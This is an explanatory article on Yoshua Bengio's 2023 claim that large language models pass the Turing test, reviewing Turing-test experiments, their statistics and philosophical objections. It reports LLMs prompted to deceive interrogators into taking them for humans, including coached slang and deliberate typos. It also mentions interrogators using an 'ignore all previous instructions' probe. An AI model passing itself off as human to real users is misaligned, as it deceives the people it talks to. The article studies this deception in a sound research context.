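# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 claim that large language models essentially pass the Turing test

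## What Bengio said in 2023

In 2023 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio stated several times, in writing and in interviews, that the best large language models essentially pass the Turing test. In the test, based on a 1950 proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing, a person chats by text with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the human. Bengio took the result as a sign that AI was moving much faster than he and most of his colleagues had expected. He brought it up when he backed a pause in developing the largest systems, and again when he testified to the US Senate. His wording changed from a flat statement that systems "currently pass" to a sentence with several hedges.

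### Bengio, language models and Turing's game

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning (*AI and Catastrophic Risk*, 2023). Deep learning builds AI out of neural networks, which are large webs of simple computing units whose connections the computer adjusts as it works through examples. When Bengio started graduate school in 1985, most AI courses taught an approach in which people typed knowledge into the machine as rules. In an interview for the podcast ACM ByteCast (2024), he said neural networks appealed to him because people only have to specify how the machine learns, which takes a few equations, rather than everything it knows.

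A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings have similar lists, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "table". What the network learns from sentences about cats therefore partly carries over to dogs, which lets it handle sequences of words that never occurred in its training text. Bengio helped to invent this technology, which would later surprise him. He presented an early model of this type in 2000. In 2014, while working on machine translation, he and his colleagues added a mechanism called attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant part of a text at each step. The transformer, the 2017 design behind modern LLMs, stacks many layers of attention.

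The company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on an LLM, in November 2022. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023.

Turing called his proposal the imitation game. In its basic form, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a computer that pretends to be human, and has to work out which is which. The computer passes if it fools the interrogator. The blogger amistrongeryet points out in *Beyond the Turing Test* that people often use "Turing test" more loosely, for a chat with a single partner in which someone who had no warning fails to notice that the partner is a program. Bengio's own descriptions of the test also involve one partner, human or machine, rather than two.

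### His view before ChatGPT

Bengio had expected machines to need at least ten years, and perhaps several decades, to master language. He gave some of his reasons in *Yoshua Bengio*, a late-2010s interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. When Fridman asked which part of the Turing test was hardest for a machine, Bengio answered that it was "the non-linguistic knowledge" people need to make sense of sentences, and he mentioned Winograd schemas.

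A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguity that only knowledge of the world can resolve. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. Readers understand both versions because they know how objects fit into containers, and Bengio thought that neural networks lacked that sort of knowledge.

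He also doubted that they would acquire it just by getting bigger. He told Fridman that the networks of the time had some understanding of their data, but that it was "very basic", and that they needed millions of examples for toy tasks that a person might learn from dozens. He said adding layers would not solve the problem. He thought the broad knowledge of a typical adult would take more computing power than was then available, but he also wanted "fairly drastic changes" in how machines learn. For instance, they might learn by acting on their surroundings and observing the results, or by studying language together with the world it describes.

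When Fridman raised the fear that AI might threaten humanity's existence, Bengio called this "a very unlikely consideration". He compared it to a meteorite destroying the Earth, which deserves some academic study but is not pressing. He thought the public would do better to discuss surveillance, autonomous weapons, jobs and discrimination. An AI "getting loose" was not consistent with what he knew of current neural networks. Both of his answers relied on the weakness of the systems of the time, so a chatbot that conversed fluently could cast doubt on both.

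### From "currently pass" to "some statistical threshold"

Bengio first made the claim while explaining why he had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The signatories also called for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people recognise synthetic content, and liability for harm that AI causes. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

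The letter described AI systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", a different and in some ways larger claim than passing the Turing test, which it does not mention. Bengio made the link to Turing himself, in the title of his post *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, which his blog's archive places in April 2023. In the post he described the systems at issue as "those that currently pass the Turing test" and can therefore trick a person into taking them for a peer. Read strictly, the phrase applies to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he notes later in the post that none existed yet. He presumably meant GPT-4 and similar systems.

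Later in the post he wrote, "We have passed a critical threshold: machines can now converse with us". He did not qualify either statement or say how often machines trick people, which people they trick, or how long the conversations last. Elsewhere in the post Bengio was more careful. He called the idea that GPT-4 would become autonomous "technically wrong", and he stressed the near-term danger of people using convincing machines for political manipulation.

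On 3 May he told the Associated Press much the same. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, reported Bengio's belief that the latest models already pass the test, "at least on the surface". That phrase is from the reporter's paraphrase, so it is unclear whether the reservation was his, and Bengio's quoted remarks contain none. He said people can talk with these systems and think they are talking with a human, and that "they're difficult to spot".

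By the summer, the hedges are certainly his own. On 25 July he appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for that hearing, Bengio (2023) wrote that science had "essentially" reached the milestone Turing proposed in 1950, which he described as the point where it becomes "challenging to discern" in a text chat whether one's partner is a human or a machine. "Challenging" is weaker than "trick", because an interrogator who tries hard could still succeed. He also wrote that ChatGPT "can feel human to many of us", which reports an impression that not everybody shares. He credited such systems with mastering "at least surface-level language" and with discussions that are proficient and creative but "sometimes unreliable". The phrase "at least" allows for deeper mastery without claiming it.

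Bengio then made his largest concession: "That is not to say that human-level AI has been reached." He used "human-level AI" to mean systems that equal or beat humans on most cognitive tasks. Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients. Bengio sided with LeCun, who held that the field had mostly worked out intuition but was still missing parts of reasoning. So on Bengio's account, a machine could reach Turing's milestone and still fall short of human intelligence in an important way, a distinction he had not drawn in April.

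Bengio published a shorter version, *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, on his blog the same day. In it, he wrote that GPT-4 "generally but superficially feels human to many of us". "Generally" allows for exceptions, and "superficially" limits the claim as "surface-level" did in the written testimony. But in the same sentence he credited AI systems with "mastering language", without qualification.

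In the statement he read aloud, Bengio told the senators that systems like ChatGPT had made a giant leap, "to the point where it becomes difficult to discern" a human from a machine, according to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He left out Turing's name, probably for brevity. (The name did come up minutes later, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalled Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control.) Without it, Bengio was no longer claiming that anything had passed a test, which makes the spoken version more modest. But he also left out "surface-level", "unreliable" and the sentence denying that human-level AI had arrived, so senators who only listened heard a less guarded account than those who read the written version.

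Bengio gave the most heavily qualified version of the claim on 12 August in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023), an essay about his change of mind. He recalled realising that top AI systems had "for the most part" mastered language and "were essentially passing the Turing test, at some statistical threshold". The biggest qualification is the threshold, which means that a machine passes if it fools a large enough share of people in a large enough share of conversations. Somebody has to decide what share is enough, and Bengio did not suggest a figure.

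In the same sentence, he used "i.e." to equate mastering language with passing the test. This also narrows the claim, because he distinguished language from what he called system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. He had taken ChatGPT's incoherent answers as a sign that it was "still way off" in such reasoning, though it could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning". He saw clear progress with GPT-4.

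Bengio seems to have held roughly the same belief from April to August, rather than retreating from it. The August essay describes what he began to think within a month or two of ChatGPT's release, so the hedged belief is older than the unhedged April post. He also never withdrew the April wording. He probably put the claim bluntly in April to alert the public and spelled it out in August because he had the space.

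Bengio repeated the claim the following year in the ACM ByteCast interview, whose transcript dates from May 2024. He allowed that people can debate the point because the test has "never been properly formally defined", but said that "in my opinion, we essentially have machines that pass a Turing test". The words "in my opinion" and "a" matter because, without an agreed definition, there are several possible tests, and a machine may pass one and fail another. Bengio added that users had since learned where LLMs are weak and where humans would do better, but that it "took a lot of work to figure that out".

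### What he relied on

In these passages, Bengio drew on his own use of ChatGPT and on the surprise he shared with other researchers, but he did not cite any experiment in which interrogators tried to tell an LLM from a person.

Bengio's first reaction to ChatGPT was to look for its failures, and he found some unusual cases in which it produced incoherent text. Over the next month or two, its general performance impressed him more and more. TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio* describes a "visceral" reaction on first using the chatbot and an adjustment that took all winter and much of the spring. His experience is clearly incomplete evidence about the Turing test, because he knew he was talking to ChatGPT. He could judge how human the replies felt, but not whether people could tell them from a human's. A skilled interrogator would also look for exactly the kind of failures he found.

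Bengio told The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023 that most AI researchers had expected the competence of ChatGPT and GPT-4 to come "maybe in 10 or 20 years". On ByteCast, he said that even Hinton was surprised, although Hinton worked at Google, which was developing very similar models. Bengio explained that researchers knew from experiments that an LLM gets better at predicting the next word as its size and training data grow, and that this improvement is regular enough to extrapolate. But they did not know how accurate its predictions had to be before it would feel like a fluent conversation partner, and he thought that nobody understood the connection even afterwards.

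Bengio thought GPT-4's progress probably came mainly from more computing power and from longer training or better data, with no fundamental change in design. That conflicts with what he had told Fridman about the need for drastic changes, and it gives his surprise some weight because he was reporting that his own forecast had failed. But his surprise is evidence about the speed of progress, not about how many interrogators ChatGPT would have fooled. Measuring that requires having people question hidden partners and counting how many are fooled.

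## What counts as passing, and whether LLMs have passed

Researchers began running such experiments on LLMs in 2023. Whether a result counts as a pass depends on the standard, and at least four are in use. Bengio was partly right when he said that the test had never been properly formally defined, but Turing was more exact than that suggests.

### Four standards

Turing first described the imitation game with people only. A man and a woman answer an interrogator's questions by text. The man pretends to be the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) treats this question as his criterion. On this reading, the machine passes if interrogators identify it no more accurately than they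 identify the man, so there is no fixed percentage for passing. If interrogators pick out the man 60% of the time, the machine passes if they pick out the machine 60% of the time or less.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. People have often used it as a pass mark anyway. In 2014 the organisers of a competition at the University of Reading relied on it to announce that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. It is a lenient standard, because a machine can meet it even if interrogators identify it correctly 70% of the time, when guessing alone would make them right half the time.

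Many recent experimenters use chance as the benchmark instead. In a three-party test, with an interrogator, a human and a machine, the machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the interrogator picks it as the human. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to only one partner, and the pass rate is the share of conversations in which interrogators judge the partner human. The fair standard is for a machine to match the pass rate of real humans in the same experiment. A 50% pass rate has no special meaning, because interrogators may lean towards one answer. If they call 60% of real people machines, a perfect imitation would have a pass rate of only 40%.

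Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the standard used. In a two-party test that the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2023, GPT-4 had a pass rate of 49.7% with its best prompt. Interrogators therefore identified it correctly 50.3% of the time, well under the 70% in Turing's forecast, so it passed by that standard. It failed if passing requires parity with humans, whose pass rate was 66%, about 16 points higher.

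An experimenter also has to decide how long the conversation lasts, who asks the questions and what instructions the machine gets. Turing mentioned five minutes in his forecast, and in 1952 he said that the interrogators should not be experts on machines. He did not say how to motivate them, or how much they and the human witness should know about each other. For example, two students from the same campus can ask each other about the cafeteria food, which strangers cannot do.

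### The two-party tests

The largest early experiment was Human or Not, a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either another player or an LLM, then guessed which it was. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the designers helped the bots by giving them backstories, slang and deliberate imperfections, and by having them leave in the middle of a game. Players also had to take strict turns and keep their messages short, which made it harder to press a point.

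Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a bot, so the bots passed 40% of the time. This meets Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, although the games lasted two minutes rather than the five he specified. The bots were still judged human far less often than people were. Since players did worse against bots than they did overall, they must have recognised fellow humans more than 68% of the time.

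Jones and Bergen's 2023 test allowed five minutes and included eight chatbots based on GPT-4, four based on GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT) and ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist by following simple rules. The 49.7% was the best GPT-4 chatbot's score, and it may be partly luck, because the highest of several scores tends to overstate ability. ELIZA did better than three of the GPT-4 chatbots and all four GPT-3.5 chatbots, according to Temtsin and colleagues, which counts against the view that the original ChatGPT passed.

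In May 2024 Jones and Bergen reported another two-party test, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the same prompt, with instructions to play a terse young person who used slang, made occasional spelling errors and did not take the game very seriously. GPT-3.5 now passed 50% of the time and GPT-4 54%, compared with 22% for ELIZA. The new prompt probably explains much of GPT-3.5's improvement relative to ELIZA. Jones and Bergen used 50% as their benchmark and concluded that GPT-4 had passed. However, humans passed 67% of the time, so GPT-4 again fell short of parity with them.

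### The three-party test

A three-party test is usually harder for a machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. When experimenters tried this format with older LLMs, interrogators correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time. The first clear success came in a study that Jones and Bergen released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in the journal PNAS in May 2026.

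For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators questioned both witnesses at once on a split screen and, after at most five minutes, said which was the human. The median game had only eight messages.

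The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with and without a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven LLMs.

| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific participants | Overall |
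|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Comparing these results with what guessing would produce shows which of them could be luck. If the true win rate is p and there are n independent verdicts, the observed rate will typically differ from p by about one standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n). With its persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 rounds, or 73%. For guessing, p is 0.5, so the standard error is √(0.25/254), or 3.1 percentage points. GPT-4.5's win rate is more than seven standard errors above 50%, a gap that luck would almost never produce.

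LLaMa won 139 of 247 rounds with the same prompt. Its 56% win rate is 1.97 standard errors above chance, just over the conventional significance threshold of 1.96, and one fewer win would have put it below that threshold. The overall rate also doesn't describe either group of participants well. Prolific participants picked LLaMa over the real human significantly more often than chance, while students picked it slightly less than half the time.

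Jones and Bergen count LLaMa's result with the students as a pass because its win rate of 45% was not significantly below 50%. But that doesn't show that the true rate is 50% or higher. The students gave only 108 verdicts on LLaMa, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 55%. If the true win rate were 36%, students would identify the human almost two times out of three.

This way of scoring also makes it easier for a machine to pass in a small experiment. Wellyanto and colleagues had an LLM imitate one particular person, and 13 of 20 interrogators who knew that person picked the real one. With so few rounds, that 65% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and Wellyanto and colleagues sensibly treat it as only suggestive. To show that a machine and a human are equal, researchers would need to say in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough verdicts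 to rule out anything larger. If they chose five percentage points, they would need almost 400 verdicts per machine, even if the win rate came out at exactly 50%.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to address part of this problem. If interrogators had been answering at random, ELIZA would also have won about half its rounds, but it won only 23%. The interrogators were therefore paying enough attention to detect a crude machine, although they might still have missed subtler differences. GPT-4.5's result does not depend on this check, because inattention cannot raise a win rate to 73%.

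One might object that 73% is too high for an imitation. Interrogators evidently noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and real people, since reversing their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so one real person might win most rounds against another. Turing's criterion supports this reply, since it only concerns how often the interrogator is wrong. Jones and Bergen concede that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

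### More time, better questions and other prompts

Five minutes may be too short for the test. In the first two groups, interrogators did better against LLaMa when their games lasted longer. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a 15-minute version with 205 Prolific participants, whose conversations had a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

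GPT-5 won 89 of 150 rounds (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). GPT-5's lead over the humans was only borderline significant after Jones and Bergen corrected for testing several hypotheses. Still, even with three times as long, interrogators could not reliably tell the human from either LLM. The students, who were harder to fool in the shorter test, did not take part in this one, so it is less clear how they would have done.

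The interrogators may also have asked ineffective questions. In the five-minute games, they made small talk in 61% of rounds and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. People who knew more about LLMs or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate. Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts, let participants practise with feedback or reward correct answers. Any of these steps might lower the machines' win rates.

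The persona prompt made a bigger difference than the extra time. Without it, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%, which was not significantly better than ELIZA's in either group. The models still received recent news, details of the game and instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

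Temtsin and colleagues suspect that such prompts are a trick. They compare the slangy young persona of the 2024 test to Eugene Goostman, whose age and nationality gave judges a reason to excuse poor answers. This complaint is reasonable for two-party tests but weaker for three-party tests, where the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. Jones and Bergen also argue that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train an LLM to behave this way without a prompt. That seems right about what LLMs can do. But someone who opens ChatGPT is not talking to a system with these instructions, so the result does not show that ordinary chatbots seem human.

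### Results that point the other way

Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's rules more closely and got the opposite result. They ran 37 rounds of the man–woman game and 37 rounds in which GPT-4-Turbo competed against a human, with no time limit. Interrogators correctly identified the man in 16 rounds (43%) and the computer in 36 (97%). By Turing's criterion, GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed. The 43% rate was not significantly different from chance, which gives some support to researchers who skip the man–woman game and use 50% as the benchmark.

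They criticise the five-minute limit in other studies, because their own rounds with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average. But they found no significant link between the length of a round and the interrogator's accuracy, and LLaMa and GPT-5 later remained convincing for 15 minutes. The model and the prompt are more likely explanations for GPT-4-Turbo's poor result. It was older than GPT-4.5, and it was instructed to write "in formal language" while frequently making grammatical errors, which is an unusual way for a student to chat. So the experiment is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo can't pass with that prompt, but weak evidence that later models with better prompts can't.

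Software can often recognise machine text when people fail to. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested whether software could identify the human in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was right 89% of the time and the LLM Claude Opus 4.6 78%, compared with 55% for the original interrogators. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found something similar with single written answers to questions about short stories. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. Human judges did better than chance, but they found GPT-5 harder to spot than GPT-4. Turing's test requires only that people miss the differences between machine and human text, so a model can pass while those differences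 remain.

Speech has been harder to imitate than text. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,968 judgments of recorded conversations, up to September 2025. Listeners judged nine speech systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems were close to human level in logic and memory, but their rhythm, intonation and emotional expression revealed that they were machines. They failed even though the listeners heard only short recordings and could not ask questions, which made the test easier in one respect.

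AI systems may be getting closer to passing as human on video. 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, reports that 26 of 54 people (48%) took a system from the company Tavus for a real person after a one-minute video call, compared with 2.4% for its predecessor. To judge whether the system matches humans, one would need to know how often real people are taken for real on the same kind of call.

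The broadest comparison is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). It tested 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including describing images and estimating colours. Only one task was conversation, so the "narrowing gap" in the title refers to imitating human behaviour in general more than to the chats Bengio had in mind.

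### The claim in 2023 and in 2026

Bengio overstated the case in April 2023 when he wrote of systems that "currently pass". GPT-4 could meet Turing's forecast, but in that year's five-minute test even the best GPT-4 chatbot fell well short of real people, and GPT-3.5 did worse than ELIZA. His August wording, that top systems were "essentially" passing "at some statistical threshold", is defensible if the threshold is the 70% in Turing's forecast, but wrong if it is parity with people. The 2024 results suggest that better prompts could have made the 2023 models more convincing than anyone had yet shown, though still less convincing than people.

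As of 2026, LLMs pass a standard three-party Turing test, so Bengio's claim now holds without the qualifier "essentially" under the conditions tested. GPT-4.5 passed decisively in five-minute text chats with non-expert interrogators, and GPT-5 also passed in fifteen-minute chats. Both needed a persona prompt, and neither was tested with trained interrogators or hours of questioning.

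## What a pass shows about intelligence

People often treat a pass as proof that a machine is intelligent. Their argument has two premises:

1. The machine passes the Turing test.
2. Only an intelligent system could pass.

The argument that a machine is intelligent because it passes the Turing test has two premises: the machine passes, and any machine that passes is intelligent. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 satisfy the first, at least in short text chats with non-experts, so the conclusion now depends on the second.

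In his 2023 Senate testimony, Bengio wrote that reaching Turing's milestone did not mean human-level AI had arrived. He still treated the milestone as a sign of how capable AI had become, which assumes that the test measures something important.

The word "intelligent" is ambiguous here. In debates about the Turing test, it usually means "something like the possession of thought or reason", in the words of the philosopher Ned Block in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Bengio's "human-level AI" describes how well a system performs, whatever happens inside it. The best-known objections to the second premise, by John Searle and by Block, concern thought, so a machine could lack intelligence in their sense and still be human-level in Bengio's.

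### Searle's Chinese room

Searle, an American philosopher, published his argument in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shape and tell him which ones to send out in response to those that come in. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols include questions about a story, and he is sending out the answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would not understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. It could therefore pass a Turing test in Chinese without understanding Chinese.

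Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply argue that by following the memorised rules he might create a second mind that does understand Chinese, and that asking Searle in English whether he understands would tell us nothing about that mind.

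The example also depends on an intuition about a man with a rulebook, and the rulebook for an LLM would be enormous. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and performs roughly two arithmetic operations per number to produce a word. At one operation per second, Searle would take about 11,000 years to write each word. Intuitions about such a strange system are a weak guide to whether it understands anything, though its size does not prove that it does.

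### Block's lookup table

Block's machine is so simple that it is much less tempting to say the whole system understands. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to a certain length, such as an hour. When the interrogator types a message, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that message, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's second message, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but it only searches a list. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

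The list would have to be extremely long. Suppose that in five minutes the interrogator sends ten messages of ten words each, and that only ten words would make sense at each point, which is a low estimate. Each message could then take 10¹⁰ forms, and the series of ten could take (10¹⁰)¹⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰. The machine needs at least one stored reply for each series. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so every atom would have to store 10²⁰ replies. Even if the interrogator sent only four such messages, the machine would need 10⁴⁰ replies, far more than all the computers on Earth could hold.

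In *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) used physics to calculate how long a machine could keep up a conversation by retrieving memorized answers. In an earlier version of his calculation, the limit was less than a minute, even with the whole known universe as the machine's memory. It fell to a few seconds when Shieber included the time needed to retrieve an answer from such a large memory.

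GPT-4.5 cannot have passed by looking up complete conversations, so it must have a more compact method that also works for messages it has never seen. Gonçalves (2024) infers in *Passed the Turing Test* that a long conversation requires some intelligence beyond memorisation.

But Block's point about what intelligence is does not depend on whether his machine could be built. The philosopher Tim Maudlin says so in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where he calls the objection about the table's size "true but beside the point". If an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, the behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove such a system need not be larger than the universe, but this assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

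Maudlin's other, better argument is an analogy with fake fruit. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, developers train LLMs to reproduce human text, so human-sounding text is weaker evidence of thought when it comes from an LLM than from a person. The second premise is therefore false as a strict rule, and a pass is evidence of intelligence only to the extent that intelligent systems are more likely to pass than unintelligent ones.

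Turing did not think behaviour alone was enough to show intelligence. Gonçalves quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well in any range of tests, but that this would "hardly be considered an adequate proof". Turing wanted the machine to learn from experience, and he considered it cheating to arrange its education to produce a structure planned in advance. Gonçalves concludes that LLMs pass, since they learn from data instead of following a script, although he does not think this makes them capable of conscious deception. The persona prompts are a problem for this reading, because Turing expected a machine to pick up human fallibility as it learned, without special coaching, and an instruction to use slang or make spelling mistakes looks a lot like coaching.

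### A test that is both too easy and too narrow

If "intelligent" refers to performance, the main question is how many abilities a short chat can reveal. One reason to doubt that it reveals many is that people readily see minds in simple programs. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room soon after she began chatting with it. Gonçalves notes that Weizenbaum's work suggested people's reactions to talking machines depend partly on their own drives and assumptions. This tendency is a serious problem for casual chats, but less so for three-party tests, where interrogators compare the machine with a person and seldom pick ELIZA as the human.

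Interrogators also seem to judge style more than reasoning. The best evidence is that the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, turning a clear failure into a clear pass. The prompt changed how the model presented itself without making it better at mathematics or planning. Most interrogators made small talk, so they gave the model few chances to fail at anything harder.

The test can reward mistakes. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks the machine to add 34,957 and 70,764. The machine waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. If it gave the right answer at once, it would reveal that it was a machine. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, complained in July 2023 that the test is "all about trying to deceive the jury", so developers have a reason to teach tricks rather than useful abilities. He also thought he could easily recognise an LLM by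 giving it unfamiliar variations on situations common in its training data.

For the same reason, a very capable system can fail the test. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's LLM Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An interrogator could still recognise a system with that ability as a machine, perhaps because of the ability itself.

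Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, defends a more modest use of the test. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person sees no difference from a human, and "aggressive probing", in which an expert looks for missing features of intelligence. Rapaport thinks LLMs can pass the first and fail the second. In his view, Turing wanted to replace the question of what intelligence is with the question of when people would treat a machine as intelligent. Jones and Bergen's results support the more modest claim that LLMs can seem human to ordinary people, which is close to what Bengio told the Senate. The results do not show what else LLMs can do.

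### Proposed replacements

Several researchers want to test a wider range of abilities without requiring the machine to hide what it is. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed in 2023 giving an AI $100,000 to turn into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, with very little human help. The AI would have to plan, negotiate and react to setbacks, which five minutes of small talk do not require. But a bad product or a lucky trend could decide the result, so we could not learn much from one attempt.

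*How to test for artificial general intelligence* (Ng, 2026) also focuses on work. In Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", the subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, uses a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. Gonçalves would keep Turing's adversarial format but replace the human interrogator with a machine that generates new challenges during the test, so that a model could not simply rely on examples from its training data.

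Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), released in 2019, tests reasoning without any conversation. The solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid changing, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues made an easier version in 2023. People got 91% of the puzzles right on average, while GPT-4 got at most 33% in any category. GPT-4 could chat well enough to fool many people, so the result suggested that a system can converse fluently without being good at abstract reasoning. The comparison was not entirely fair, because people saw pictures and GPT-4 received the grids as numbers.

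Newer models have done far better on tests in this series. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and must work out its goals without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The setup greatly affected the score, as persona prompts do in the Turing test.

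### The dispute over human-level AI

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. They begin with GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test but do not rest their argument on it. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think leading LLMs meet the first two, and that few humans meet the third. They argue that no single test is decisive, but that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour and should judge machines the same way.

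In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what Bengio calls human-level AI.) They point out that the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it affects only the lowest tier of Chen and colleagues' evidence.

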